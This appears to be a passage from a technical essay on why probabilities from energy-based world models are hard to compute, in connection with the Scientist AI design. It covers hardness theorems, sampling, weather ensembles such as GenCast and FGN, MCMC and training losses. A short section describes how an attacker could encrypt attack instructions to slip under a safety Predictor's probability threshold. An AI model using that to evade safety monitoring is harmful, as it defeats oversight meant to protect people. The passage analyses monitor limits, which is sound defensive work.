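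Strauss and Oliva (2021), in *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, use the same chain rule to build a practical model. They train one network to output the distribution of any single variable given any subset of the others. Chaining these distributions gives any joint, marginal or conditional probability. Each step needs a partition function over only one variable, which they estimate by importance sampling. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because the network learns its conditional distributions from data rather than deriving them from a given energy function over complete configurations.

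The argument also works for approximate answers. At each step we can choose the more probable value, so every factor is at least about one half. If each of the 784 answers is within 0.0001 of the truth, the relative error per factor is at most about 0.0002, and the product is off by at most about 17%. A fast method for approximating all the answers would therefore approximate Z.

Conversely, a fast method for approximating Z in every context would let us answer every question, since each answer is a ratio of two values of Z. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate counting and approximately uniform random sampling are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in running time. Their theorem assumes that the problem is self-reducible, meaning that fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. *Approximating spin systems on planar graphs* (2026) describes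 approximating a partition function as equivalent to sampling from its Gibbs distribution.

### Hardness theorems

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a sudoku. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast method for finding a solution. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP or #P, respectively.

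A small construction shows how a yes-or-no question can inherit this difficulty. Take n switches and a list of rules about them, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". Checking one setting against the rules is easy, but deciding whether any setting satisfies all of them is NP-hard. Now add a variable s and define the weights as follows:

- If s is 1, a world has a weight of 1 when the switches satisfy the rules and 0 otherwise.
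- If s is 0, every world has a weight of 2^−n / 100, so that these worlds have a total weight of 0.01.

If no setting satisfies the rules, the probability that s is 1 is zero. If at least one does, the probability is at least 1/1.01, or about 99%. An estimate within 0.49 of the true probability is therefore enough to determine whether the rules have a solution. Estimating the probability even this roughly is NP-hard, although every weight is easy to compute and there are only two answers.

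Dagum and Luby proved a theorem of this kind in 1993 for Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from a conditional probability table for each variable. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can approximate every conditional probability in every such network to within any fixed error below one half. The same limit applies to fast randomized methods, unless they can solve every problem in NP. A Bayesian network is already normalized, with Z equal to 1, and is easy to sample from. The difficulty comes from the context, which rules out most worlds and creates a new partition function over the rest. So even a world model that can compute the exact probability of every video may be unable to compute the probability of rain given what a witness saw.

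Finding a world with the lowest energy can be easy even when adding up the weights of all the worlds is hard. Roth showed in 1996 that approximating the number of solutions is intractable for several very simple kinds of rules. One kind has only rules of the form "a or b", which are always satisfied by turning everything on. *Approximating spin systems on planar graphs* proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the number of ways to color a map on a plane with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. Every such map has at least one of these colorings, and fast algorithms find one. If every valid coloring has an energy of 0, finding one gives the lowest energy but doesn't help with computing the total weight.

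Salakhutdinov and Murray modeled handwritten digits with restricted Boltzmann machines. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can estimate the probability of a given configuration for every such machine, even to within a factor of e^(Kn), where n is the number of visible units and K is any constant. For 784 pixels and K = 1, this factor is about 10^340. They also proved, under the slightly stronger assumption that NP differs from RP, a class of problems with fast randomized algorithms, that no fast randomized algorithm can draw samples from close to the right distribution for every machine.

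Some hardness results concern much finer precision. *Going deep, reaching further* (Reinhart and De les Coves, 2026) studies the Ising model, a network of variables with values +1 and −1, where each link adds +1 to the energy if its two ends agree and −1 if they differ. With three variables, all linked, two configurations have energy 3 and six have energy −1, so Z = 2e^−3 + 6e. Because e is not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, no other pair of counts gives the same Z, so anyone who knows Z precisely enough can work out how many configurations have each energy. For large networks, that would solve a #P-hard counting problem.

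Reinhart and De les Coves prove that computing a ratio of partition functions is as hard as computing a partition function itself. The proof compares the network with one that has no links, whose partition function is 2^n, so multiplying the ratio by 2^n gives the network's own partition function. However, these results apply to exact values and to approximations with an exponentially small error. A useful probability needs far less precision, so theorems about coarse approximation matter much more for a Scientist AI. For example, if the true probability is 82%, a 10% error in the ratio Z_yes / Z_no changes it to about 80% or 83%.

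### Where hardness begins

For some energy functions, Z can be approximated quickly and reliably, and the line between these and the hard ones can be sharp. In the hard-core model, each site in a network is either occupied or empty, and two neighboring sites can't both be occupied. An allowed arrangement with k occupied sites has weight λ^k, where λ is positive. According to *Subquadratic Counting via Perfect Marginal Sampling* (2026), for networks in which no site has more than Δ neighbors, fast approximation of Z is possible up to a critical value of λ and impossible above it, assuming RP ≠ NP.

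The critical value is (Δ − 1)^(Δ−1) / (Δ − 2)^Δ, which is 1.05 for five neighbors and 0.76 for six. At λ = 1, where every allowed arrangement has the same weight, a fast approximation exists for all networks with up to five neighbors per site, but not for all networks with up to six.

The threshold moves if the network has more structure. *Approximating spin systems on planar graphs* gives a fast randomized approximation for networks that can be drawn on a plane without crossing lines, however many neighbors each site has, if λ is a small enough constant. For bipartite networks, where sites fall into two groups and links run only between the groups, researchers have found neither a fast approximation nor a proof that one would be NP-hard, even at λ = 1. *Separations between #BIS and #IS* (2026) calls this a central open problem in approximate counting. Fast methods do exist, for all values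 of λ, for random bipartite networks where every site has the same number of neighbors, so typical cases can be easy even when the difficulty of the worst case is unknown.

### Limits on models that avoid the sum

If the world model's energies are hard to sum over, one could replace it with a model that makes summing easy. Blondel and colleagues' exact conversion to token scores seems to provide one, but it doesn't limit the size of the network that computes the scores.

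*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the size is limited. It writes the probability of the next symbol as Z(prefix + symbol) / Z(prefix), where Z(s) is the total weight of all texts that begin with s. This is the ratio formula applied to the proposition that the next symbol is a particular one. The paper constructs weights that are easy to compute for a complete text but make the next-symbol probabilities NP-hard even to approximate. As with the switches, the reason is that checking a finished solution is easy, but knowing which first step leads to a solution can require finding one.

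It follows that an autoregressive model cannot fit these distributions if its parameter count and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text, however much data and computation go into training it. This assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of stored advice. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but also widely believed. P/poly is the relevant class for neural networks because trained parameters are a form of stored advice.

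Lin and colleagues describe three alternatives, each with a drawback. Energy-based models can represent the distributions, but sampling and normalization are slow. Autoregressive models with hidden variables can represent them too, but computing the probability of a given text becomes slow. A lookup table makes all of these operations fast but needs an enormous number of entries.

The same reasoning applies to the Predictor in the Scientist AI design, because it is a network of limited size that has to answer conditional queries quickly. More computation should bring it closer to the posterior, but the amount it needs for the hardest queries may grow faster than any polynomial. How well a network can learn shortcuts for the queries people actually ask is an empirical question.

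Other models allow fast sums because of their structure, including certain probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) shows that converting an arbitrary distribution into such a circuit is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to approximate it. A designer could still train a circuit from scratch, but there is no general way to convert an existing world model into one.

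### The permanent

The clearest example of the gap between exact and approximate sums is the permanent of a matrix. Suppose n workers each have to take one of n jobs, and the entry a_ij measures how well worker i suits job j. The weight of a complete assignment is the product of its n entries, so its energy is the sum of their negative logarithms. The permanent is the total weight of all n! assignments, and is therefore the partition function. (An assignment of this kind is also called a perfect matching.)

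Suppose a 3-by-3 matrix has 2 as its top-left entry and 1 everywhere else. Two of the six assignments give the first worker the first job, each with weight 2, and the other four each have weight 1. The permanent is therefore 8, and the probability that the first worker gets the first job is 4/8, or 50%. In general, Z_yes for this question is a_11 times the permanent of the matrix left after removing the first row and column, so the probability is a ratio of two permanents.

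The determinant of the matrix has the same n! products, but half of them have a minus sign. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in polynomial time, whereas the permanent is #P-complete even if every entry is 0 or 1. But algorithms can find the single best assignment in roughly n³ steps.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small algebraic circuit computes the permanent. An algebraic circuit starts from the matrix entries and constants, and only adds and multiplies. The conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the families of polynomials that have small circuits, and VNP contains exponentially large sums of such polynomials. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026),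 Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for an n-by-n permanent must have size at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), while OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Ω hides a constant factor, and both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial.

They are still far from the best known method, which takes about 2^n steps, or about 10^301 for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, Anthropic's lower bound for that matrix is only about 3 million, roughly three times its number of entries.

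The theorem also doesn't settle what ordinary computers can do. They can compare numbers, inspect individual digits and choose what to do next, none of which an algebraic circuit can do. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that no one knows whether a computer can solve #P problems in polynomial time. P versus NP is also open.

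The theorem does not apply to approximation either. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda found a fast randomized method for approximating the permanent of any matrix without negative entries, and published it in full in 2004. It takes a random walk among assignments that are complete or have exactly one worker and one job left over. It starts with a matrix whose permanent is easy to compute, gradually changes it into the target, and multiplies the estimated ratios between successive totals, much as annealed importance sampling does. Unlike annealed importance sampling in general, it is guaranteed to reach any chosen accuracy with high probability in polynomial time. A later version takes roughly n^7 steps for an n-by-n matrix. For n = 100, that is 10^14, while 2^n is about 10^30.

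An energy-based model always satisfies the restriction to non-negative entries, because its weights are exponentials. The restriction matters because, with mixed signs, large terms can cancel almost completely, and small errors in those terms can be larger than what is left. So for assignments, exact yes-or-no probabilities are #P-hard, but a computer can approximate them reliably. The theorems about switches, map colorings and restricted Boltzmann machines show that reliable approximation isn't possible for many other energy functions.

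### Learned models and hard questions

Worst-case theorems state that every fast method fails on some energy functions and some questions, but they don't establish whether it fails on the energy functions that training produces. Long and Servedio's theorem allows errors of hundreds of orders of magnitude for restricted Boltzmann machines, but Salakhutdinov and Murray's estimates of Z for their three small machines were all within a factor of about three. One difference is that the proof uses connection strengths that grow faster than the number of visible units, while trained machines usually have much weaker connections. Reinhart and De les Coves also leave open where practical learning problems lie between the easy and hard cases in their classification.

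The theorems also depend on unproved assumptions. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that solving rules like those for the switches takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it, and he puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. An NP-hard question may therefore take less time than researchers expected, but still more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

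Hard questions also come up outside proofs. For example, a safety system might have to judge whether an encrypted file contains instructions for an attack. If only one key turns the file into readable text, the file practically determines the answer, so the exact posterior is close to 0% or 100%, but there is no known fast way to find out which without the key.

A Predictor could still be calibrated on such questions. If 2% of encrypted files contain attack instructions, it can answer 2% for each. The hardness theorems limit how closely a system can match the exact posterior, but they don't prevent its stated probabilities from matching frequencies. However, someone who wants to get an attack past a safety system's 5% threshold can encrypt it. The Predictor will still answer 2% for that file, and if many attackers do the same, more than 2% of encrypted files will contain attack instructions.

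## Estimating the probability by sampling possible futures

Someone who can sample possible worlds from a model in proportion to their probability can estimate the probability of an event without adding up any weights. For example, they can estimate the probability of rain tomorrow by sampling a thousand possible tomorrows and calculating the fraction that are rainy. Sampling and approximate counting are equally hard in the worst case, so sampling doesn't get around the hardness theorems, but it works well for some very large models.

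### Counting futures

The procedure, known as Monte Carlo estimation, has four steps:

1. Fix the context x, such as the weather up to now.
2. Draw n complete futures from the model, given x.
3. Decide for each future whether the proposition y is true in it.
4. Report the fraction of futures in which y is true.

Weights play no part in the last step, because a future with twice the weight already turns up twice as often.

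Averaging the futures before judging each one can give the wrong answer. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 meters per second, from the east or from the west with equal probability. Every possible future is windy, but averaging the two winds gives no wind. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found this kind of error in GraphCast, an earlier weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast produces a single forecast close to the average of the possible futures, and it strongly underestimates wind speeds. Their own model, GenCast, draws separate futures and has almost no such bias.

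### How many futures it takes

Let p be the model's probability for the proposition and p̂ the fraction among n independent futures. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = 738, so about 740 samples are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a forecast for the whole planet needs no more samples than a forecast of a coin toss, although each sample may take far more computation. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

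The number of draws needed can rise sharply if the context includes later events. Suppose we want to know where a storm was on Wednesday, given that it reached Florida on Friday. With a model that only runs forward in time, we can draw storms and discard those that miss Florida. If one in a thousand reaches Florida, we need about 740,000 draws to get 740 usable futures.

For rare events, an error of 0.05 is far too large. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 93% chance that none of 740 sampled futures contains it, which makes the estimate 0%. That estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, but it incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens. The typical relative error is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reducing it to 10% for this event takes about a million futures. When none of n futures contains an event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is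 below about 3/n, which is 0.4% for 740 futures.

### Weather forecasts

For decades, weather services have forecast by counting simulated outcomes. ENS, the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs a physics simulation 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member.

GenCast replaces the simulation with a diffusion model. It describes the world's weather at one moment with 84 maps of 720 by 1,440 points, or about 87 million numbers. It takes the two most recent states and random noise, and refines the noise in 20 steps into a possible state 12 hours later. Doing this 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, which contains 2.6 billion numbers and takes about 8 minutes on a single chip. Price and colleagues call the joint distribution intractable to represent explicitly, much as LeCun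 does for video, but they only need to sample from it. They estimate the probability of a cyclone at a given place and time as the fraction of the 50 sampled forecasts that have one there at that time.

GenCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2018 and tested on data from 2019. It beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as the temperature staying below 20 degrees or below 20.1 degrees. GenCast's Brier scores were also significantly better than those of ENS on yes-or-no questions about extreme heat, cold and wind, including events beyond the 99.99th percentile. For extremely low air pressure, some of the improvements were not statistically significant.

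To check calibration, Price and colleagues compare how far apart the ensemble members are with how far their average is from the actual weather. The ratio of the two is usually close to 1, as it should be. But it is an average over the globe, so overconfidence in one region can cancel underconfidence in another.

Price and colleagues also measured how valuable the forecasts would be to people deciding whether to prepare for a cyclone. If preparing costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a cyclone exceeds 1%. For people in this position, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than those of ENS one day ahead and 106% more five days ahead. This measure doesn't test calibration, because Price and colleagues chose the probability threshold for acting that worked best in hindsight. Halving all of a forecaster's probabilities would not change the result.

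An ensemble of 50 also adds sampling noise. For an event with a probability of 50%, the typical error is 7 percentage points. An event with a probability of 1% is absent from all 50 members 61% of the time, and the forecast is then 0%. Even a perfect model is therefore slightly miscalibrated if we draw only 50 futures from it.

The evidence is weaker for predicting whether it will rain than for predicting temperature or wind, because Price and colleagues didn't trust the rainfall records enough to include rain in their main results. *WeatherNext 3* reports large improvements in rain forecasts from a newer DeepMind model trained on satellite estimates of rainfall.

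### Training on one place at a time

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster model called FGN. It uses only one pass through a neural network for each six-hour step and produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute. All the randomness in a step comes from 32 random numbers, which adjust the network's calculations the same way everywhere on the globe. In tests on 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and the spread of its members generally matched its errors well.

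The 56 members come from four separately trained networks, 14 from each. Using several networks allows for uncertainty about which model is right. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to do the same by averaging over theories. But four networks trained on the same data are a very small sample of the possible models. Suppose only a quarter of the networks that training could produce predict a certain storm. All four will then miss it 32% of the time, however many members each supplies.

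FGN's training scores each variable at each location separately. The network makes two forecasts, and the penalty is their average distance from the true value minus half the distance between them. On average, this penalty is lowest when the forecasts' spread matches the real uncertainty. It depends only on the marginal distributions, meaning the distribution of each variable at each location by itself. If two towns each have a 50% chance of rain, the chance of rain in both can be anything from 0% to 50%, and the expected penalty is the same in every case.

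FGN nevertheless learned much about how the weather in different places is related. Alet and colleagues scored forecasts of regional averages and maxima, which depend on these relationships. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages and 7.5% on maxima, although GenCast's training covers whole weather maps. FGN was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which combines two components that FGN's training scores separately. A simpler version of FGN, with a single smaller network and no training on multi-step forecasts, still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

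Alet and colleagues speculate that because FGN has only 32 random numbers, the easiest way for it to get the distribution right at every location is to learn how locations vary together. They stress that nothing guarantees this. A separate model for each town could have perfect marginal distributions and no relationship between towns. The small number of random inputs may also cause a known flaw, a faint honeycomb pattern in some of FGN's maps, by forcing neighboring points to vary together too closely. During development, the team had to replace one of the trained networks because it produced unstable forecasts.

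Good probabilities for simple propositions are therefore weak evidence about compound ones, such as "the storm will hit both ports".

### The 2026 hurricane season

FGN's average hurricane track is about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's is two days ahead. Some of this gain comes from detecting cyclones more reliably in the sampled futures, rather than from the futures themselves. The program that finds cyclones works better on FGN's forecast maps, which are 6 hours apart, than on GenCast's, which are 12 hours apart. Alet and colleagues therefore also tested a 12-hour version of FGN, and its errors were still smaller than GenCast's from two days ahead onward.

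They also built an extension of FGN that predicts cyclones directly. DeepMind has since developed its cyclone forecasts further and made a model freely available in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports up to an extra day of warning.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports DeepMind's forecasting record through September 6, 2026. In the Atlantic and the Pacific, DeepMind predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. On storm strength, DeepMind only matched the center, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both. DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell also shifted far more than the official ones.

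These figures measure how far a forecast was from the outcome, but not how good its probabilities were. The energy score measures both, by extending the CRPS to several variables. Despite its name, it doesn't involve an energy function. HurriLab, a weather technology company, used it to compare ensembles for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's ensembles came first, followed by other AI ensembles, with the physics-based ones a distant third. Three days ahead, DeepMind predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles were at least a day late and too far west. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western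 Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. DeepMind did strikingly well on this storm, but testing calibration takes many storms.

GenCast and FGN are samplers that turn random noise into a forecast, and neither outputs an energy for the finished forecast. The counting procedure, sample sizes and scoring methods carry over to an energy-based world model. The ability to draw an independent future with a fixed amount of computation does not, and neither do the decades of daily outcomes from which GenCast and FGN learned the right frequencies.

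### Drawing futures from an energy function

An energy function only scores futures, so a separate method has to generate them. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods do this by repeatedly changing a single configuration. The best-known is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from any configuration and repeatedly proposes a change, such as flipping one variable. If the change lowers the energy, the algorithm accepts it. If the change raises the energy by Δ, the algorithm accepts it with probability exp(−Δ) and otherwise keeps the current configuration. (When some changes are more likely to be proposed than their reverses, the rule includes a correction.) In the long run, the chain visits each configuration in proportion to its weight.

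With wet grass as the context, rain had an energy of 1 and no rain an energy of 3. From "no rain", the algorithm always accepts a switch to "rain". From "rain", it accepts a switch to "no rain" with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, so it stays in "rain" for 7.4 steps on average. It spends 7.4 out of every 8.4 steps there, or 88%, which is the probability we found by normalizing. The calculation uses only the energy gap of 2, because Z cancels from the ratio of two probabilities. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out that a new context doesn't require a new Z either. The algorithm keeps the grass wet and changes everything else.

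For images or weather maps, blind changes are very inefficient. Langevin dynamics uses the gradient of the energy to choose better ones:

new x = x − η × gradient + √(2η) × random noise

Here η is the step size and the noise follows a standard bell curve. Programs often leave out the accept-or-reject test, which biases the samples. For the energy x²/2, whose distribution is also a bell curve, a step size of 0.2 makes the variance 11% too large. This error can matter much more for rare events than for common ones. The probability that x is positive is still 50%, but the probability that x exceeds 3 is 64% too high.

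Successive configurations also resemble each other, so 740 steps give a much less precise estimate than 740 independent futures would. If the yes-or-no answer has a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 199 steps give about as much information as one independent draw. An error below 0.05 then takes about 147,000 steps.

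### Groups of worlds that a chain rarely leaves

Delays are much worse when the plausible worlds form separate groups. Suppose a dry world has an energy of 0 and a rainy world has an energy of 1, which makes the probability of rain 27%. To get from one to the other, the chain must pass through a world with an energy of 15, in which it rained but the streets are dry. If the chain proposes steps in both directions equally often, it takes about 13 million steps on average to get from the dry world to the rainy one. A run of a million steps that starts in the dry world has a 93% chance of never reaching the rainy one, in which case the estimated probability of rain is 0%, with an error bar of zero.

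The standard check, which Gelman and Rubin proposed in 1992, is to start several chains in very different places and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. For a yes-or-no question, a natural choice is to start half the chains in worlds where the proposition is true and half in worlds where it is false. If the two halves still differ after a long run, the samples are not yet usable.

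It also helps to count how often a chain crosses from yes to no and back. If the time between crossings varies randomly, as it usually does when the barrier is high, the typical error in the odds is 45% after ten round trips and 10% after 200, regardless of how many steps each trip takes.

Neither check can detect a group of worlds that no chain starts in or reaches. If harm could happen in a way that nobody considered when choosing the starting points, the chains may all give similar probabilities that are far too low.

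Lowering the inverse temperature β makes barriers easier to cross. At β = 0.2, a barrier of 15 acts like a barrier of 3, and crossing it takes about 80 steps instead of 13 million. Parallel tempering runs copies of the chain at several values of β and occasionally swaps their configurations, using a rule that again needs only energy differences. Large models need many copies, because swaps between neighboring values of β rarely succeed unless the copies have similar energies.

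A trained sampler could also propose whole futures, with the Metropolis–Hastings rule correcting its errors. But the correction is very slow for futures that the sampler rarely proposes. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* warns that samplers fitted to an energy function in the usual way tend to miss some groups of plausible configurations.

### Rare events

Importance sampling can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 with far fewer than a million futures if it draws from a distribution in which the event is common. Suppose a river's level follows a standard bell curve and a flood occurs when it exceeds 3.72, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If we instead draw levels from a bell curve centered on 3.72, about half of them are floods. We weight each flood by the ratio of its original density to its new density, which is at most about 1/1,000. About 420 samples are enough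 for a relative error of 10%.

The method can fail badly if the event can happen in more than one way. Suppose a level below −3.72 is also a disaster, because the water supply runs out. The true probability of disaster is then 2 in 10,000, but samples centered on 3.72 practically never include a drought, so the estimate remains 1 in 10,000 with a small error bar. A safety system that checks for only one known way that harm can happen could underestimate the risk for the same reason.

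Splitting is an alternative when nobody knows which distribution to draw from. It divides the rare event into stages, such as a river rising past a series of four marks. If the river has a 10% chance of reaching each mark once it has passed the one before, its chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. At each stage, the method restarts many simulations from those that got that far. With about 3,600 independent samples per stage, or 14,400 in all, the estimate has a relative error of about 10%.

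For a yes-or-no question, a simple way to use an energy function is to add a constant B to the energy of every world in which the proposition is false. This multiplies the odds of yes by exp(B), so we can sample using the altered energies, count the answers, and divide the resulting odds by exp(B). For a probability of 1 in 10,000, B = 9.2 makes the two answers about equally common, and 400 independent samples give the odds to within about 10%. The best value of B depends on the probability we are trying to estimate, so in practice we raise B until both answers appear often. The chain must still be able to cross between yes and no.

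### Estimating the ratio of two totals

Chemists face the same problem when they calculate which of two states of a molecule is more common. The answer depends on the difference between two free energies, just as the log-odds of a proposition do. In 1976 Charles Bennett published the acceptance ratio method, which estimates this difference without estimating either free energy. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) explains the method in terms of the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

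Draw one set of worlds in which the answer is no and another in which it is yes. For each world, calculate the probability of accepting a switch to the other answer if everything else stays the same. In equilibrium, switches in the two directions must balance, so

Z_yes / Z_no = (average acceptance from no to yes) / (average acceptance from yes to no)

For the lawn without any context, rain had an energy of 1 with wet grass and 5 with dry grass, while no rain had an energy of 3 with wet grass and 0 with dry grass. Among worlds without rain, the average acceptance probability for a switch to rain is 5.4%. Among worlds with rain, the average for a switch to no rain is 15.1%. Dividing the first average by the second gives the odds of rain, 0.357, or a probability of 26%.

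The chains don't have to make the switches, so one can stay among the yes worlds and another among the no worlds. The barrier between the two answers then no longer slows the calculation, but each chain must still explore its own side properly.

Bennett's best version uses a smoother acceptance rule that includes the unknown ratio, so the calculation starts from a guess and repeats until the result stops changing. Martino shows that this is a case of optimal bridge sampling. The method is also equivalent to training a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, if training adjusts only the unknown ratio.

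Martino also describes two simpler estimators of a single total. Ordinary importance sampling, like the annealed version, underestimates log Z on average, while reverse importance sampling, which uses samples from the model itself, overestimates it on average. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one is inaccurate. A small gap is evidence that both are accurate only if the samples from the model cover all its important groups.

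The acceptance ratio method needs worlds that are plausible under both answers. If the model scores whole videos, it has no separate rain variable to switch. Every clip is either rainy or dry, so no clip fits both answers, both acceptance rates are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Even with a separate variable, the overlap can be tiny. Suppose rain and no rain are equally probable, and each of 20 independent details, such as a puddle on a certain street, is present on 90% of rainy nights and 10% of dry ones. Switching only the rain variable then succeeds about once in 130,000 attempts.

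Chemists solve this by changing one energy function into the other in small steps, as annealed importance sampling does, and applying Bennett's method to each pair of neighboring distributions. With 20 steps in the puddle example, neighboring distributions overlap by about 80% or more. The log-odds are the sum of the logarithms of the 20 ratios, so the errors add up. If each logarithm has an independent error of about 0.05, the typical error in the log-odds is 0.22, enough to change a probability of 50% to 56%.

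## Checking that the energies give the two answers the right relative weight

Suppose an energy function gives the dry worlds nine times the total weight of the rainy ones, although it rains on half of the nights. Even a perfect sampler will then estimate the chance of rain at 10%. Drawing a million worlds instead of a thousand narrows the error bar around 10% but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 50%. LeCun and colleagues made this point in 2006, when they attributed the quality of the probabilities to how a model estimates its energies from data. Training has to set the energy gap between the two answers correctly, and several common training methods fail to do so.

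### Losses that fix only the order of the energies

Training adjusts an energy function to minimize a loss. The simplest loss is the energy of the observed data, but minimizing it can make the energies useless. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, consider the energy x²/(2σ²), where training chooses σ. The average energy of any data set is lowest when σ is infinite, but the energy is then zero for every x. Maximum likelihood training prevents this by minimizing the energy plus log Z, because log Z grows with σ.

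When Z is infeasible to compute, a loss can compare the energies of right and wrong answers instead. The perceptron loss is the energy of the right answer minus the lowest energy of any answer, so it is zero whenever the right answer has the lowest energy. The hinge loss is zero only if the right answer's energy is below every wrong answer's by at least a chosen margin.

Suppose it rains on 70% of nights with a certain forecast, and let g be the energy of "no" minus the energy of "yes", which is the log-odds of rain. With a margin of 1, the average hinge loss is

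0.7 × max(0, 1 − g) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 + g)

This is lowest at g = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. That is close to 70% only by coincidence, because g = 1 is also the best value if it rains on 51% or 99% of nights. The log loss, which for two answers is the logarithmic score, is lowest at the true log-odds.

| Loss | Learned probability if it rains on 51% of nights | On 70% | On 99% |
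|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Hinge, margin 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Log | 51% | 70% | 99% |

LeCun writes in his lecture slides *Energy-Based Learning* that "differences of energies must be just so" for a model that has to supply a conditional density. With two answers, the log loss gets these differences right with hardly any computation. With many answers, its gradient raises the energy of each one in proportion to its probability, which again requires the partition function. Much current work doesn't need the differences to be right. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, for instance, presents models that predict by searching for the candidate with the lowest energy, so their success depends on where the minimum lies and is little evidence that the energy differences are correct.

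Gutmann and colleagues describe contrastive learning, which applies the log loss to whole configurations by training a classifier to tell real data from samples of a reference distribution. With enough data, the best classifier's output is log p − log q, where p and q are the densities of the data and the reference. If q is known, adding log q gives log p, and therefore the correct energy differences. The method works best when the reference resembles the data, because if the two are easy to tell apart, many different classifiers score almost perfectly and the log ratio remains uncertain.

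### Two clusters with the wrong shares

Score matching avoids computing the normalizing constant Z by fitting only the gradient of the energy to the data. Guth and colleagues found that this can leave the relative depth of two separate energy valleys arbitrary.

Suppose the values of x form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on −10 and +10, and the question is whether x is positive. If the clusters are equally common, the answer is 50%. If the left one holds 90% of the values, the answer is 10%. In both cases the gradient of the energy is

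x + 10 − 20 r(x), where r(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − 20x))

Here r(x) is the probability that a value at x came from the right-hand cluster, and c is the logarithm of the ratio of the left cluster's share to the right cluster's share. For equal clusters c is 0, and for a 90/10 split it is 2.2. Changing c from 0 to 2.2 changes the gradient by about 10^−85 at the center of either cluster. At x = 0 the gradient goes from 0 to 8, but outside the strip from −0.5 to 0.5 the change is always below 0.01. Only about one value in 10^21 falls inside that strip.

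The gradient does contain the relative weight, because adding up the difference between the two gradients across the strip gives 2.2, exactly the change in the log-odds. But training can't learn the gradient where it has no data. Score matching minimizes the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared gap between the gradients, and for these two distributions that divergence is about 10^−21.

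Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, used two bell curves of this kind to demonstrate the problem. They proved that the Fisher divergence goes to zero as the clusters separate, whatever their shares. In one of their examples, the model placed half of its probability in a cluster that was absent from the data, and the divergence was still only 5.5 × 10^−8. A world model with this flaw could give a 50% probability to a kind of event that never happens. The problem also occurs with discrete variables. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) found that a discrete version of the divergence was nearly constant for two well-separated groups of counts.

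More data would eventually help if some of it fell between the clusters. Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* that, under mild conditions, a Fisher divergence of zero guarantees identical distributions if the possible values form one connected region. If the possible values form separate regions, there is no such guarantee, even with unlimited data.

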